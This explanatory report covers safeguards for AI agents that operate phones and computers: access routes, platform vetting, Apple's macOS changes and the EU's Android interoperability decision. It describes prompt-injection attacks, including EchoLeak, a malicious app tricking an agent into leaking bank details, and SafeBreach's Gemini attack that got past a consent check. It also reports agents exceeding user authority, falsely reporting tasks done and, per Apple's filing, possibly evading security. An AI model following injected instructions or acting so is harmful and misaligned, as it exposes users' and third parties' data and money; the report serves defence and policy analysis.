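# Safeguards for AI agents with broad device access: platforms, law and technical controls

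## What can an agent with broad device access do, and what can go wrong?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions toward a goal its user has set. For example, it can open a booking app and reserve a table, rather than only suggest a restaurant as a chatbot would. An agent with broad device access works on a personal phone or computer, where it can read the screen, files and messages and act in many apps on the user's behalf.

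The large platform companies are building such agents into their own systems. In June, Apple (2026) announced Siri AI, a rebuilt assistant that searches the user's messages, emails and photos, answers questions about what is on the screen and takes actions across apps. Apple planned a beta release for later in the year. A Google help page from mid-2026, *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, describes how the Gemini assistant orders food, books rides and fills grocery carts by operating the apps itself. At the time, this worked on recent Pixel and Samsung phones in the United States and Korea. The access that makes these products useful also makes their failures serious, and companies, regulators and researchers disagree about who should control it.

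### How an agent works

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Asked for My Data?*, studied agents on Android, iOS and HarmonyOS, Huawei's phone operating system. All of them work in a loop. The agent reads the user's request and the current screen, picks an action such as tapping, typing or switching apps, performs it, and reads the screen again to decide on the next step. It stops when the model judges that it has reached the goal. Nobody can inspect the sequence of actions beforehand because it isn't written in advance. What the agent saw in one app stays in its context, the text the model reads at each step, and can affect what it does in the next app.

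For example, a user who has invited four friends to dinner on Thursday might tell the agent to move it to Friday. The agent opens the invitation email to find the restaurant and the guest list. It checks that Friday evening is free, updates the calendar and messages the guests. The restaurant has no table on Friday, so the agent cancels the Thursday booking in one app, then reserves a table elsewhere in another app and pays the deposit. An instruction of a few words has led the agent to read private mail, contact other people and spend money. The calendar entry is easy to change back, but it is harder to undo a message the guests have already read or recover a deposit the new restaurant will not refund.

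An ordinary app could not do this, because phone operating systems put each app in a sandbox that keeps it out of other apps' private files and databases. To access anything outside its sandbox, such as contacts, photos or location, an app has to request permission, and the system blocks whatever the user has not granted. The restaurant app therefore cannot read the invitation email. Without an agent, the user has to read the email and type the details into the restaurant app.

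The agent takes over that job, and the sandbox does not stop it. The email app displays an email, the restaurant app accepts typed text, and neither event breaks a rule. Wu and colleagues stress that data can cross between apps this way while isolation and permission checks work as designed. *AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a project to rebuild Android around agents, traces the problem to the design of today's operating systems, where permissions guard the boundary of each app but do not cover sensitive data once it is in the agent's context.

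### Who is involved

Besides the user and the agent, the dinner involves the agent provider, which is the company that offers the agent, and the model developer, which is the company that trained the model inside it. These can be different firms, even among the largest companies. According to Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*, Bloomberg reported that the largest model behind Siri AI derives from a version of Gemini that Google licenses to Apple for about $1 billion a year.

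Platform owners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft control the operating system. The device maker builds the phone and decides what comes preinstalled. App developers wrote the email, calendar, messaging and booking apps the agent operates. Third parties, here the four guests, have their addresses and messages on the phone but never agreed to let an agent read them.

One company can hold several of these positions. On a Pixel phone running Gemini, Google is the agent provider, model developer, platform owner and device maker. When a start-up's agent runs on another company's model on a Samsung phone, four companies hold these positions, and each can plausibly blame the others if the deposit goes to the wrong restaurant.

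### The routes to access

The agent can get into an app by six main routes, which differ greatly in how much they let it see and do.

**Structured integration** lets an agent act through functions that an app's developer has chosen to expose. Android's version is AppFunctions. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* explains that the developer of a calendar app might declare a function that creates an event from a title and a start time. A software library lists the app's functions in a file, Android indexes the file, and the agent searches the index, picks a function and fills in the details. The app then runs the function and returns a result. In one of Google's examples, an assistant uses one function from each of two apps to find a recipe in an email and add the ingredients to a shopping list. Apple's counterpart is App Intents, and *Getting started with the App Intents framework* tells developers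 that they decide which actions and data to make available, typically only a subset of what the app holds.

This is the narrowest route. The agent sees what the function returns and can do what the function does. If a restaurant app exposes "find a table" but no "cancel booking", the dinner task stops at the cancellation. Android lets an app call other apps' functions only if it holds a special permission, which goes only to authorised system assistants, so the app developers' consent is not enough to let a start-up use this route. (An EU decision of July 2026 requires Google to open it to rivals.) According to Google's developer reference page *android.app.appfunctions*, from the Android version code-named Cinnamon Bun onwards, the app being called receives an empty value instead of the caller's identity. It can no longer tell which agent is calling, which matters for tracing errors.

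In screen automation, the agent reads an app's screen and simulates taps and typing, without the app exposing any functions to it. Google's *Android Computer Control* describes the framework for this on Android. An assistant requests a session covering up to six apps, and the system shows the user a permission dialog. The apps then run in the background on a virtual display, where the assistant repeatedly captures screenshots, works out an action and performs it. Only one session can run at a time, and the user can take over at any point.

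Within those apps, the agent can see and press whatever the user could. While looking for one booking, it may come across the user's home address and order history. The app developer does not have to change anything and, in Google's design, has little say. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* tells developers that they are "fully in control" of App Functions, whereas with Computer Control the assistant preloaded by the device maker is in control. Assistants that users install themselves do not get access to this framework.

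**Accessibility services.** Agents from outside companies have also been able to control Android devices by registering as accessibility services, a category meant for screen readers and similar aids for people with disabilities. Google's *Create an accessibility service* shows that such a service can run in the background, read the text and buttons on the screen as a structured tree, click, scroll, swipe and press the Back button. Blind users need these functions, but they also let an agent automate the screen without the virtual display or the six-app limit.

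Google's Play store policy, *Use of the AccessibilityService API*, prohibits most agents from using this route. An app may not use the interface to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions". The policy still allows fixed scripts of the form "if X happens, do Y" and verified tools whose core purpose is to help people with disabilities. A general voice assistant does not qualify as such a tool, even if some of its users have a motor impairment. The policy applies only to apps distributed through the Play store.

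**System-level input injection.** Software with Android's INJECT_EVENTS permission can insert taps and keystrokes into the system as if the user had made them, so an agent with this permission can in effect control the phone. *Add INJECT_KEY_EVENTS permission*, a code change by the developer Jimmy, shows that Android's source code gives the permission the protection level "signature". The system therefore grants it only to software signed with the same cryptographic key as the operating system, so in practice the device maker controls who gets it. A ZTE phone launched in December 2025 grants it to Doubao, an assistant from the Chinese company ByteDance, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*.

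**Full disk access.** Computers isolate programs from one another less strictly than phones do. On a Mac, the Full Disk Access setting lets a program read files across the disk, including stored mail and messages that macOS would otherwise block. An agent with this access could find the dinner invitation without opening the email app, but it could also read ten years of other correspondence. Some assistants have narrower access. Gemini on macOS works with local files only in folders that the user has connected, according to Google's privacy information.

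**Login tokens.** When someone signs in to a website, the site gives the browser a token, usually stored in a cookie, that replaces the password on later visits. Anyone who holds the token can act in the account from any machine. Gemini can carry out tasks in a remote browser, and Google states that it processes the user's login cookies there. With the right tokens, an agent could move the whole dinner while the phone is switched off, and no sandbox or permission on the phone would apply. *Your new AI agent wants your passwords, should you say yes?* (2026), in The News International, reports that some agents ask for the user's email password and credit card. Joe Sullivan, a former security chief at Facebook, told the paper that consumers should "start narrow". He had booked a rental car through an agent that morning without giving it access to his account with the rental company.

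### What leaves the device

Function calls, simulated taps and disk reads all happen on the device, but the model that chooses them may run on a server. If it does, any data it uses from the device must be sent to that server.

Apple says the search index and the tools that act inside apps stay on the device, while its models run partly on the device and partly on servers it calls Private Cloud Compute. It says no one, including Apple, can access the user's data on those servers, and no data remains stored there. Outside experts can inspect that system. But Scientific American cautions that some of the processing may take place in Google's data centres, and that until Apple opens that arrangement to the same inspection, users must largely take Apple's word that it is secure.

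Gemini taps through apps in a virtual phone environment on the device, but its screenshots may leave the device. They can include anything visible in the app, and if the user has left the Keep activity setting on, trained human reviewers look at them and Google uses them to improve its services. A stranger could therefore read a guest's reply about a health problem without the guest's consent, although the user has legally consented. It is less clear where Google's wider set of phone features run. Techlicious, a consumer technology site, reported that the company would not specify at a briefing which of them run on the phone and which on its servers. The remote browser is the simplest case because the session itself runs off the device.

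### Four ways to fail

Suppose the user finds a deposit paid to the wrong restaurant. This could have at least four different causes, and the card statement would look the same for all of them. A safeguard that works against one cause may do nothing about another.

The first kind of failure is honest error. No attacker is involved, and the agent tries to do what the user asked but gets it wrong, perhaps because two restaurants in the city have the same name. Google warns that Gemini may tap the wrong button, add the wrong quantity to a cart, complete a purchase without permission or report a task as done when it is not. Better models should make these mistakes rarer, but an agent that runs thousands of errands will still make some.

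An agent can also complete a task without error and still exceed the authority the user gave it. For example, an agent asked to move a dinner to Friday might find that the only free table requires a prepaid menu at €90 a head, and pay for five people at a price the user would never have agreed to. Or it might explain the change to the guests by quoting a private email about the user's divorce. People tell an agent their goals but not the limits, because another person would guess them. Wu and colleagues treat the task itself as setting the scope of what the agent may do with data, which is sensible but leaves a lot to interpretation. Exceeding authority can also be hard to distinguish from honest error. An unapproved purchase could be either, depending on whether the agent misread a button or decided that buying was part of the job. Meta's agent Muse has reportedly sent emails that its user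 never asked for.

Agents can also be manipulated, most importantly through prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in content that the agent reads and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. This works because the model receives the user's request and a stranger's email in the same stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably marks the first as a command and the second as material to read. In the dinner case, an email in the same thread might contain a restaurant's name and an instruction to pay its deposit, written in white text on a white background. Google lists similar possibilities, such as a changed delivery address or an order placed without confirmation.

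The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of an assistant that can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can send information out. The agent moving the dinner has all three, since it reads the calendar, opens other people's emails and sends messages. Scientific American describes a real case from 2025, when researchers at the company Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work, and called it EchoLeak. An attacker only had to send an email containing instructions. When the recipient later asked Copilot about something unrelated, it followed those instructions, and the stolen data left through an image that the software loaded by itself, without the victim clicking on anything. EchoLeak is evidence that the attack works on a commercial product, though Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone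 was known to have used it.

The agent here is what computer security has long called a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it by someone without that authority. The sender of the email has no right to use the user's card, but the agent does, so the booking app receives a normal payment from the user's own phone. The usual access check establishes only whether a program may do something, not for whom it is doing it.

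A malicious app can also manipulate an agent with text that is visible to the user. In the main example from Wu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to check on a refund in a malicious shopping app. The app displays a notice that the refund status requires "refund account verification". The agent opens the banking app, reads the card number and balance, and types them into the shopping app. If it tries to skip the step, the app withholds the refund status and repeats the demand. Wu and colleagues also describe two variants that target the phone's contacts. In one, the agent uses the ordinary Share button to send a contact card to the malicious app, which may reveal more than the agent itself has read. In the other, it taps Allow when the app requests access to the address book. This last variant is the worst of the three, because the app can keep reading the contacts long after the refund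 query is over. In all three, the agent exceeds the authority the user gave it, as in the prepaid menu case, but here an outsider planned it.

The last possibility is that a dishonest provider designs the agent to do things the user does not want, such as copying the address book or steering bookings towards restaurants that pay a commission. Google (2025) justified its accessibility rule partly on these grounds, arguing that apps which plan and act through that interface can get round Android's privacy controls and do things without the user's knowledge. A confirmation screen is a reasonable defence against honest error, but it offers very little protection if the dishonest company wrote the screen. A more capable or more obedient model does not help either.

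### Three proposed safeguards

Under platform gatekeeping, the platform owner decides what access each piece of software gets, through review, certification, special permissions and revocation. In its dispute with the EU, Apple defends this approach by arguing that having to give rival assistants the same deep access as Siri would expose users to risks that Apple's own architecture keeps under control.

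Legal rules bind those who build and use agents, whichever company controls the device. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* argues that platforms can admit rival agents safely because data protection law (the GDPR) and product security law (the Cyber Resilience Act) still apply, and because users decide which agents to trust with which features.

Technical controls limit what an agent can do, regardless of who made it or what instructions it has. Zhao and colleagues claim that an operating system can hide private values from the agent, track them across apps and block a forbidden transfer when the agent attempts it.

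## How far can platform owners protect users by deciding which agents get access?

Platform owners control access through several checks, some before an agent reaches any user and some long afterwards. Suppose, for example, that a start-up has built the agent that moved the dinner and now wants people to install it on their phones.

### From submission to revocation

The start-up signs its software with a cryptographic key. The signature shows who published the software and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the software is safe. The platform owner can cancel the signature later.

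The next step is store review, where automated scans and human reviewers check the app against the store's rules. Google's ban on agents that plan and act through the accessibility interface applies at this point. An agent that passes still runs in a sandbox, like any other app. Two Google security executives, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), report in their post *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity work this way on Android and have tens of millions of daily users.

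Moving a dinner takes deeper access, so the start-up needs a permission that ordinary apps do not get. Apple controls some of these permissions through entitlements, which are rights it grants to a particular developer and the system checks when the app runs. On Android, the device maker often decides, as ZTE did when it let Doubao inject taps and keystrokes.

After release, the platform owner looks for harmful agents through scans of installed apps, user complaints and reports from security researchers. If it finds one, it can remove the app from the store, withdraw the special permission or cancel the signature so that devices refuse to run the software. Any of these steps can protect people the agent has not yet harmed, but none can retrieve an address book that the agent has already copied to a server.

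A platform owner's approval tells users less about an agent than about a simple app such as a calculator. Reviewers examine the version submitted to them, but much of an agent's behaviour comes from a model that may run on the provider's server. The provider can then replace that model, or rewrite its standing instructions, without submitting anything for review. Protecting users from agents therefore depends more on monitoring them after approval and being able to revoke their access.

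### Apple's changes on the Mac

Apple's recent restrictions apply to the Mac, where people can install software from outside its store. Under one of them, macOS 27 no longer asks the user when an app tries to read files belonging to another developer's app. It refuses automatically, according to *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*, and a user who wants to allow access has to find the right entry in the privacy settings.

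Full Disk Access gets around protections of this kind. On 2 October 2026, Apple announced that it would make the permission harder to grant, without saying when or how. *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Apple's reasons. Apple said the permission largely bypasses the Mac's privacy controls so that backup apps can work, and that some developers were using it in ways that could expose files, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding this. It also pointed to the people at the other end of those messages, such as the four guests in the dinner example.

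Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, called the explanation about backups "nonsense" and listed some of the apps that had the permission on one MacBook Pro, including a launcher, a news reader, an American football game and Apple's own image editor, Pixelmator Pro. Voorhees agreed that agents posed a real risk but feared that Apple meant to shut out every app that was not for backups.

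The design that appeared in a test version of macOS 27.3 in November was milder than that. Tsai (2026) describes the steps in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*. When the user adds an app, the default button offers access only to chosen folders. To give full access, the user must click "Bypass System Protections", confirm each type of data separately, turn the access on, enter a password and confirm once more. A warning sign then stays beside the app's name in the settings.

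Apple also divided the permission that lets one program control others. In macOS 27.2, a single switch covered everything from sending email to recording the keyboard. *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026), quoting the news site 9to5Mac, describes two categories in version 27.3. One is for assistive technologies, which need an entitlement from Apple. The other is for automation tools, and the user picks which apps they can control. A user could let the dinner agent control Mail but not Messages.

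Most users do not have these controls yet. Apple gave developers a release candidate on 7 December, and it will become the public version if no further bugs turn up, according to MacRumors' *macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Release Candidate Now Available for Developers* (2026).

Apple has mostly left the decision with the user, but made it slower and better informed. That matches the position of its chief executive, John Ternus, who called agents promising but said users must know which permissions they have granted, according to 每经网's *苹果发出警告* (2026), a Chinese news report. A user determined to give a dubious agent full access can still do so. Apple does decide who can avoid the new steps. Makers of backup software and assistive tools can apply for entitlements that preserve the old procedure for new installations, but general-purpose agents fit neither category. Permissions granted before the update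 also stay in force, so people who had already given an agent access to the whole disk will not have to reconsider, even though they may have the most reason to do so.

Another weakness of the folder option, Tsai points out, is that an app can't tell the system which folders it needs or find out which ones the user has allowed. The app has to explain to the user what to select. Apple's support page advises users who are unsure to contact the developer. That is reasonable if the developer is honest, but a dishonest one could tell them to share more than the app needs. The option also has no read-only setting, so an agent that only needs to read the documents in a folder can change or delete them.

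Apple may later start reviewing agents individually. Levytam (2026), in *Apple Considers an App Store for AI Agents [Gurman]* relays a report by Bloomberg's Mark Gurman that the company has discussed an App Store for agents. Downloading an iPhone app could automatically install its companion agent. A dedicated store would give Apple an obvious place to review agents, but automatic installation would remove a point at which users now choose whether to have one.

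Apple may have limited ability to supervise agents from outside developers, according to the annual report (Form 10-K) it filed with the US securities regulator on 3 November. EconoTimes' *Apple Warns AI Agents Could Exceed Permissions and Trigger Hard-to-Reverse Actions* (2026) summarises the risks. Apple warned that agents, whether its own or other companies', might exceed the access they have, resist instructions, get around security measures, or delete data and complete transactions that are hard to undo. An early mistake in a long task could grow with each step. Apple also said that agents may be hard to predict, test and audit.

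The filing is weak evidence of how likely these failures are, because companies write risk sections partly to protect themselves from lawsuits and so tend to list whatever might go wrong. Apple also described no incident involving an agent of its own. The remark about testing and auditing deserves more attention, because any platform owner that wants to certify agents would have to do both.

### Android and Windows

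On Android, an agent's access depends heavily on how it was installed, since preloaded assistants can use Computer Control and downloaded ones can't. Kleidermacher and Liderman defend this arrangement, writing that device makers build deeply integrated features themselves or with vetted outside AI developers, while everyone else works inside the sandbox.

The start-up therefore needs good security and must also persuade a company such as Samsung to do business with it. A device maker choosing a partner will consider revenue and brand as well as safety, so even thorough vetting is part of a commercial negotiation. In the EU, the July 2026 decision replaces some of this with a certification process, over Google's objections.

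Windows started out much more open. An ordinary desktop program can already read the user's documents and send clicks and keystrokes to most other programs, so an agent needs little special permission to do damage. Microsoft's admission rules apply to agents that use Windows' newer features for agents. In October 2025, the company said these agents must be signed by a trusted source, which lets it block any that prove malicious. In the test versions that followed, the features stayed off until an administrator turned them on. An agent that runs as an ordinary program can avoid these rules, although antivirus software may still catch it.

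### The case for leaving the decision to the platform owner

Kleidermacher and Liderman argue that Google and the device makers have information nobody else has. Suppose a popular agent starts copying contact lists after an update. Each victim may notice one strange message, or nothing. A company that receives security data from a huge number of phones can see that all the affected ones have the same agent, and it can cut off that agent's access everywhere at once. A regulator would probably take longer because it would have to collect complaints first.

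They also argue that Google and the device maker have more to lose than an outside developer if the phone isn't safe, because customers expect them to protect it and will blame them if they don't. This argument is persuasive when the developer is a small company that could close down after a scandal and reopen under another name, but weaker for OpenAI or Meta, which have reputations to protect.

The third part of the argument is that there is no settled definition of a safe agent. Kleidermacher and Liderman note that the European standards body ETSI published baseline security requirements for AI systems only in December 2025, and that these do not yet address threats specific to agents. An independent laboratory would therefore be certifying agents against incomplete requirements. Google is willing to consider outside assessments, but it wants to keep the power to approve, suspend and revoke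 agents' access with itself and the device makers.

That argument is not enough to support Google's position, because if there is no mature test for agents, Google does not have one either. This reduces its advantage at the approval stage, though it can still notice a bad agent later and stop it. That ability would justify giving platform owners an emergency power to suspend an agent, but it does not obviously justify letting them decide which agents may compete in the first place.

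The evidence in the post is also mostly about fraud in general. Kleidermacher and Liderman cite global scam losses of $442 billion in one year and a sharp rise in fraud that uses AI. Those figures show that criminals target phones, but they don't measure how many victims an agent harmed or a vetting process saved. Twelve security specialists, several from firms that sell testing and certification, signed the post in support of closer consultation with experts.

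Better evidence comes from ordinary apps. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2021) analysed a security company's records from 12 million Android devices in 2019. Google's Play store accounted for 87% of all app installations but 67% of unwanted ones, which include malware and lesser nuisances. Play therefore did better than its share of installations would predict, but it was still the source of most unwanted installations. Preinstalled software accounted for about another 6%, which is a problem for a system that treats preloading as a sign of trust.

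App stores publish counts of rejected apps, but these cannot replace research of this kind because they include only what reviewers caught. A store can count the bad apps it missed only after someone else finds them. The 2019 figures also overstate how well review would work for agents. A reviewer can find malicious code in an app, but an agent that a stranger can take over by email may contain none.

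### When the judge has an agent of its own

Apple, Google and Microsoft all offer assistants that compete with the agents they admit. In *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, Viticci (2026) expresses some sympathy with the complaint that the changes are convenient for Apple. Siri AI has capabilities comparable to Full Disk Access, but it does not go through the same permission steps or appear in the list of apps with that permission. iOS 27.3 also lets Siri AI do more in and across Apple's apps and lets developers create actions for it (MacRumors, *Third iOS 27.3 and macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Public Betas Now Available*, 2026). Customers who see a page of red warnings for another company's assistant and none for Siri AI could easily conclude that Siri AI is safer.

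A warning about Siri would do little to protect Mac users from a dishonest Apple, because Apple wrote the operating system and they already have to trust it with their data. But Siri AI can also misread a request, and it reads emails from strangers just as a rival's agent does. Because of these risks, users have as much reason to want limits on which folders or apps Siri can access as they do with any other company's agent.

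Viticci ultimately favours the new controls. People who know what they are doing can still give Codex or Claude access to the whole disk, and people who distrust Meta or OpenAI can now try those companies' agents on a few folders, which might even help Apple's rivals. This argument holds because Apple leaves the final choice to the user. Under Android's rule for Computer Control, a downloaded assistant cannot get the same access as a preloaded Gemini, however many times the user confirms. Both companies have the same conflict of interest, but Android's rule can keep a competitor out altogether.

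Unclear criteria make the conflict of interest harder to police. Tsai could not tell from Apple's notice whether the entitlement for backup apps only skips the warnings or also allows something that other apps can no longer do. When a device maker vets a partner in private, outsiders know even less. A rejected provider may suspect that it was rejected to serve a competitor's commercial interest, but will have trouble proving it. Platform owners could address much of this problem by publishing the test they use and their own agents' results on it.

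Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar want a more thorough change in *Position*, a paper for the 2025 ICML machine learning conference. They expect the dominant platforms' agents to increase surveillance, make it harder for people to switch to competitors and entrench the companies already in charge. They expect much the same from firms trying to replace those platforms, so using an agent from OpenAI instead of Apple or Google would not in itself solve the problem. They propose "agent advocates", which users control and which work for users' benefit. To make such agents possible, they call for public access to computing power and to capable models that no platform owns, open standards on interoperability and safety, and regulation that stops platforms from shutting out competition.

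The paper argues a position and reports no experiment, so it does not test its forecast about platform agents. Its argument is strongest on the kind of harm that platform vetting handles worst. For example, a platform owner has little reason to reject an agent for steering dinner bookings towards restaurants that pay commission if its own agent earns money the same way. But an agent controlled by its user is not necessarily secure. It can still follow a hidden instruction, and a criminal can call any program an agent advocate. Someone would still have to tell real agent advocates from fake ones, which is presumably why the proposal includes safety standards. The proposal would give that job to someone with less at stake in the result.

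### What vetting can detect

Vetting works best against a dishonest provider. A reviewer can find out who owns the company, compare its privacy promises with the data its app sends, and refuse a developer with a record of abuse. The threat of losing access then gives the provider a reason to keep behaving well. Reviewers can also partly measure honest mistakes by running an agent through many sample errands and counting errors such as wrong bookings.

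Testing whether an agent will stay within its authority is much harder, because the limits depend on what each user would have wanted. EconoTimes cites an October 2026 Associated Press report that Meta's Muse agent told a buyer where a user lived and arranged a collection without the user's knowledge. Meta linked the disclosure to permissions the user had granted when connecting a Marketplace profile. Checking the provider's identity or signature would not have helped, because nobody doubted who had made Muse.

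Even a platform owner's own agent can be vulnerable to prompt injection. In SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), the security researcher Or Yair describes an attack on Gemini for Android, Google's own agent. Gemini can read out a user's notifications, which can contain text from anyone able to message the phone. Yair showed that instructions in such a message could take over the conversation without a malicious app on the phone. Gemini could then invent messages from the user's real contacts, open the windows in a connected home or start a video call that streamed the user. The attack could also plant false information in Gemini's long-term memory, which is shared across devices on the user's account.

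Google had already strengthened Gemini after the same team's earlier attack through calendar invitations. As far as Yair could tell, one of the new defences checked whether the user had agreed before Gemini took a sensitive action. Yair got past it by making the conversation used for the check differ from the one the user saw, so that a "yes" to a harmless question counted as consent to another action. A reviewer who tested the strengthened Gemini against the earlier attack could have approved it in good faith and missed this one.

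SafeBreach reported the problem on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier, a filter for hostile instructions, had dealt with the attacks. The Hacker News (2026) found no sign that anyone had used the technique outside research. SafeBreach demonstrated that the attack was possible but did not report how often it succeeded over many attempts.

Google's repair reached users automatically, which supports the case for central control. But Google made the repair as the provider of Gemini, and any competent provider can update a filter for its own agent. Only a platform owner has the power to suspend an agent until a flaw is fixed. SafeBreach's timeline includes no suspension during the almost three months between its report and Google's confirmation. Perhaps none was warranted, since nobody is known to have been attacked. If a rival's agent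 had the same flaw and the same deep access, Google would want the power to decide whether it, too, could stay in service for three months while its provider worked on a fix.

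## What happens when the law orders a platform to admit rival agents?

In the European Union, Google is due to lose part of its power to choose which agents get deep access to Android. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires this as one of its duties on "gatekeepers", very large platform companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. The European Commission, which enforces the Act, designated Android as a covered service in September 2023, and Google has had to comply since March 2024.

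### The duty to share access

Article 6(7) of the DMA requires a gatekeeper to let other companies' products use the hardware and software features that its operating system controls, free of charge and as effectively as its own products do. If Gemini can operate other apps on an Android phone, a rival assistant must be able to do so too. The gatekeeper may still take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to stop this access from compromising the integrity of its operating system, assistant or other features, but must justify them.

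A lot depends on what "integrity" covers. Suppose a hidden instruction in an email makes the dinner agent forward the user's private correspondence to a stranger. Android still works as designed, so the attack probably hasn't compromised its integrity, even though it has seriously breached the user's privacy.

The Commission took a narrow view of the exception in March 2025, when it decided how Apple must open iOS to other companies' connected devices, such as headphones and watches. The competition law scholar Alba Ribera Martínez quotes its reasoning in Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026). The Commission found that lawmakers had considered cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for restricting access but had settled on integrity alone. It added that a gatekeeper can't exclude companies merely because it doesn't trust them, since nobody else can verify that judgement. If applied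 strictly to agents, this reasoning would have left Google very little room to vet them.

The main argument for forcing platforms to give rivals access is timing. The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2026), citing earlier work by Scott Morton and colleagues, argues that without regulation rivals will not get access equivalent to the gatekeeper's own. Ordinary competition cases can take a decade to produce a remedy, whereas the DMA's duties apply in advance. If most people choose an assistant in the next few years and let it learn their habits, a remedy in 2036 would come too late to help the companies they didn't choose.

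The European Commission says that about 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android phones, and that Gemini has almost exclusive use of the features an assistant needs to act in other apps. Google can reply that rivals such as ChatGPT are already popular on Android. Their popularity shows that they can compete as chatbots, but it is weak evidence that they could compete with Gemini at tasks that involve acting in other apps, such as rescheduling a dinner.

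The European Commission opened proceedings in January 2026 to specify what Google must do, published draft measures in April and adopted its final decision on 16 July. Such proceedings do not establish whether a company has broken the law and cannot end in a fine, but the resulting decision is legally binding (*Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026).

### The eleven features

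The decision covers 11 Android features. Google may require certification for five of them, known as restricted features, and must open the other six to any app.

| Feature | What a rival assistant gains | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Long press | The user can open it by holding the home button or navigation handle | No |
| Wake-word detection | It responds to its own spoken phrase, even with the display off | No |
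| Ambient data | It receives live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| System-level on-device models | It can use AI models already on the phone, such as Gemini Nano | No |
| On-device model implementation | It can install and run its own models with the same resources as Google's | No |
| Background execution | It keeps working while the user does something else | No |
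| Centralised app data | It can search data that apps have stored on the phone and agreed to share | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | It can offer unprompted suggestions based on the screen, location and other signals | Yes |
| Structured integration | It can call functions in other apps, such as "send a message" | Yes |
| Screen automation | It can operate apps in a separate virtual window | Yes |
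| System integration | It can change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |

(Ribera Martínez counts twelve features, working from the April draft, which divided them differently.)

The dinner agent would mostly need structured integration and screen automation. Google has to make eight of its own apps, including Gmail, Calendar and Messages, available through structured integration, so the agent could use it to find the invitation and change the calendar entry. The agent could use screen automation for a restaurant app that exposes no suitable function.

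Google must provide the features free on every manufacturer's Android phones, and they must work as well for rivals as for Google. It can't require the user to make the rival the phone's default assistant first, or add cumbersome settings or unnecessary friction. Apple's new procedure for Full Disk Access on the Mac, which doesn't apply to Siri AI, would be hard to defend under these terms. Device makers can still sell preinstallation and default placement, so a start-up without a Samsung deal will still be harder for customers to find, but it will no longer need the deal to get deep access.

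Google's most persuasive objection concerns ambient data. Kleidermacher and Liderman argue that malware makers want continuous background access to microphones and screens, and that the decision gives this access to unvetted apps. Bologa (2026) reports in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door* that Google also asked to restrict the six open features. The Commission refused because rivals would get only what Google's own services already have, but it left Google free to ask again.

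The Commission's reason makes sense for competition, but it doesn't explain where the Commission drew the line. An app needs certification to search the messages that other apps have stored, but not to watch the screen while the user reads those same messages. If an uncertified app can also run in the background and connect to the internet, it could record a great deal of someone's private life without pressing a button in another app.

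The user does have to consent, and rivals must meet the same conditions for consent and awareness as Google. Rivals should therefore be able to get what Kleidermacher and Liderman call "hidden" access only to the extent that Google's own services have it. But Bologa points out that people may understand why an assistant needs to hear a conversation and still be unable to judge whether it will keep the recording secure. Certification could help with that, but the Commission has ruled it out for now for some features, including ambient data.

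### How an agent would get certified

Google must publish draft terms for certification by 1 February 2027 and consult the Commission and other companies on them. The final terms are due by 1 May 2027, when Google must also start accepting applications. Each assessment may take no more than four weeks. Google has until 1 August 2027 to make the features work as part of Android 18, so the start-up behind the dinner agent could be certified before the features are available. Google has until 1 August 2028 to add one further function, which lets several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time.

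Paragraphs 120 to 137 of the measures set out the scheme, and Ribera Martínez quotes the main conditions. Google writes the detailed criteria, which must be transparent, objective, precise and non-discriminatory. It may not add commercial requirements, such as a share of a start-up's revenue. An agent that meets the criteria becomes a "Qualified AI assistant", while other kinds of software can seek access through a separate process.

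Under paragraph 125, the criteria can require an assistant to show "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it interpret what the user wants and act on it independently. This would stop a torch app from claiming that it needs to operate the user's bank account. But the requirement has little to do with safety, and a strict reading could exclude a simple agent that does one job reliably.

The condition most relevant to safety requires the assistant to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which presumably include prompt injection. The developer must also keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems and have procedures for checking how well its assistant resists attack. Bologa adds that the measures address user intent and data minimisation, the principle that a service should collect no more data than it needs. Google's own services must meet the same conditions.

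As written, certification would examine much more than the provider's identity. But the phrase "adequately hardened" sets no limit on how often an agent may obey a hidden instruction and still pass. Even a rate of one in a hundred attempts could be too high, because an attacker can easily send a hundred emails. Google will have to set a limit, or some other test, in its terms.

The four-week limit protects applicants from a competitor that would rather keep them waiting, and a start-up short of money needs that protection. But it leaves little time to test an unfamiliar agent against many kinds of attack. After SafeBreach reported the flaw in Gemini, Google knew exactly what to look for but still needed almost three months to confirm its repair.

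### Outside certifiers, suspension and the bypass

The start-up can submit its agent to a Trusted Certification Authority, an independent body that assesses agents under the scheme, rather than to Google. Kleidermacher and Liderman object that apps could then obtain the restricted features "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers".

Google keeps more control than this suggests. By Ribera Martínez's account of paragraph 134, Google approves the certification authorities, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals. A rival could get its agent certified without Google approving that agent, but only by an authority Google had accepted. The arrangement seems reasonable given Google's conflict of interest, though it seems odd that Google also chooses who hears its competitors' appeals.

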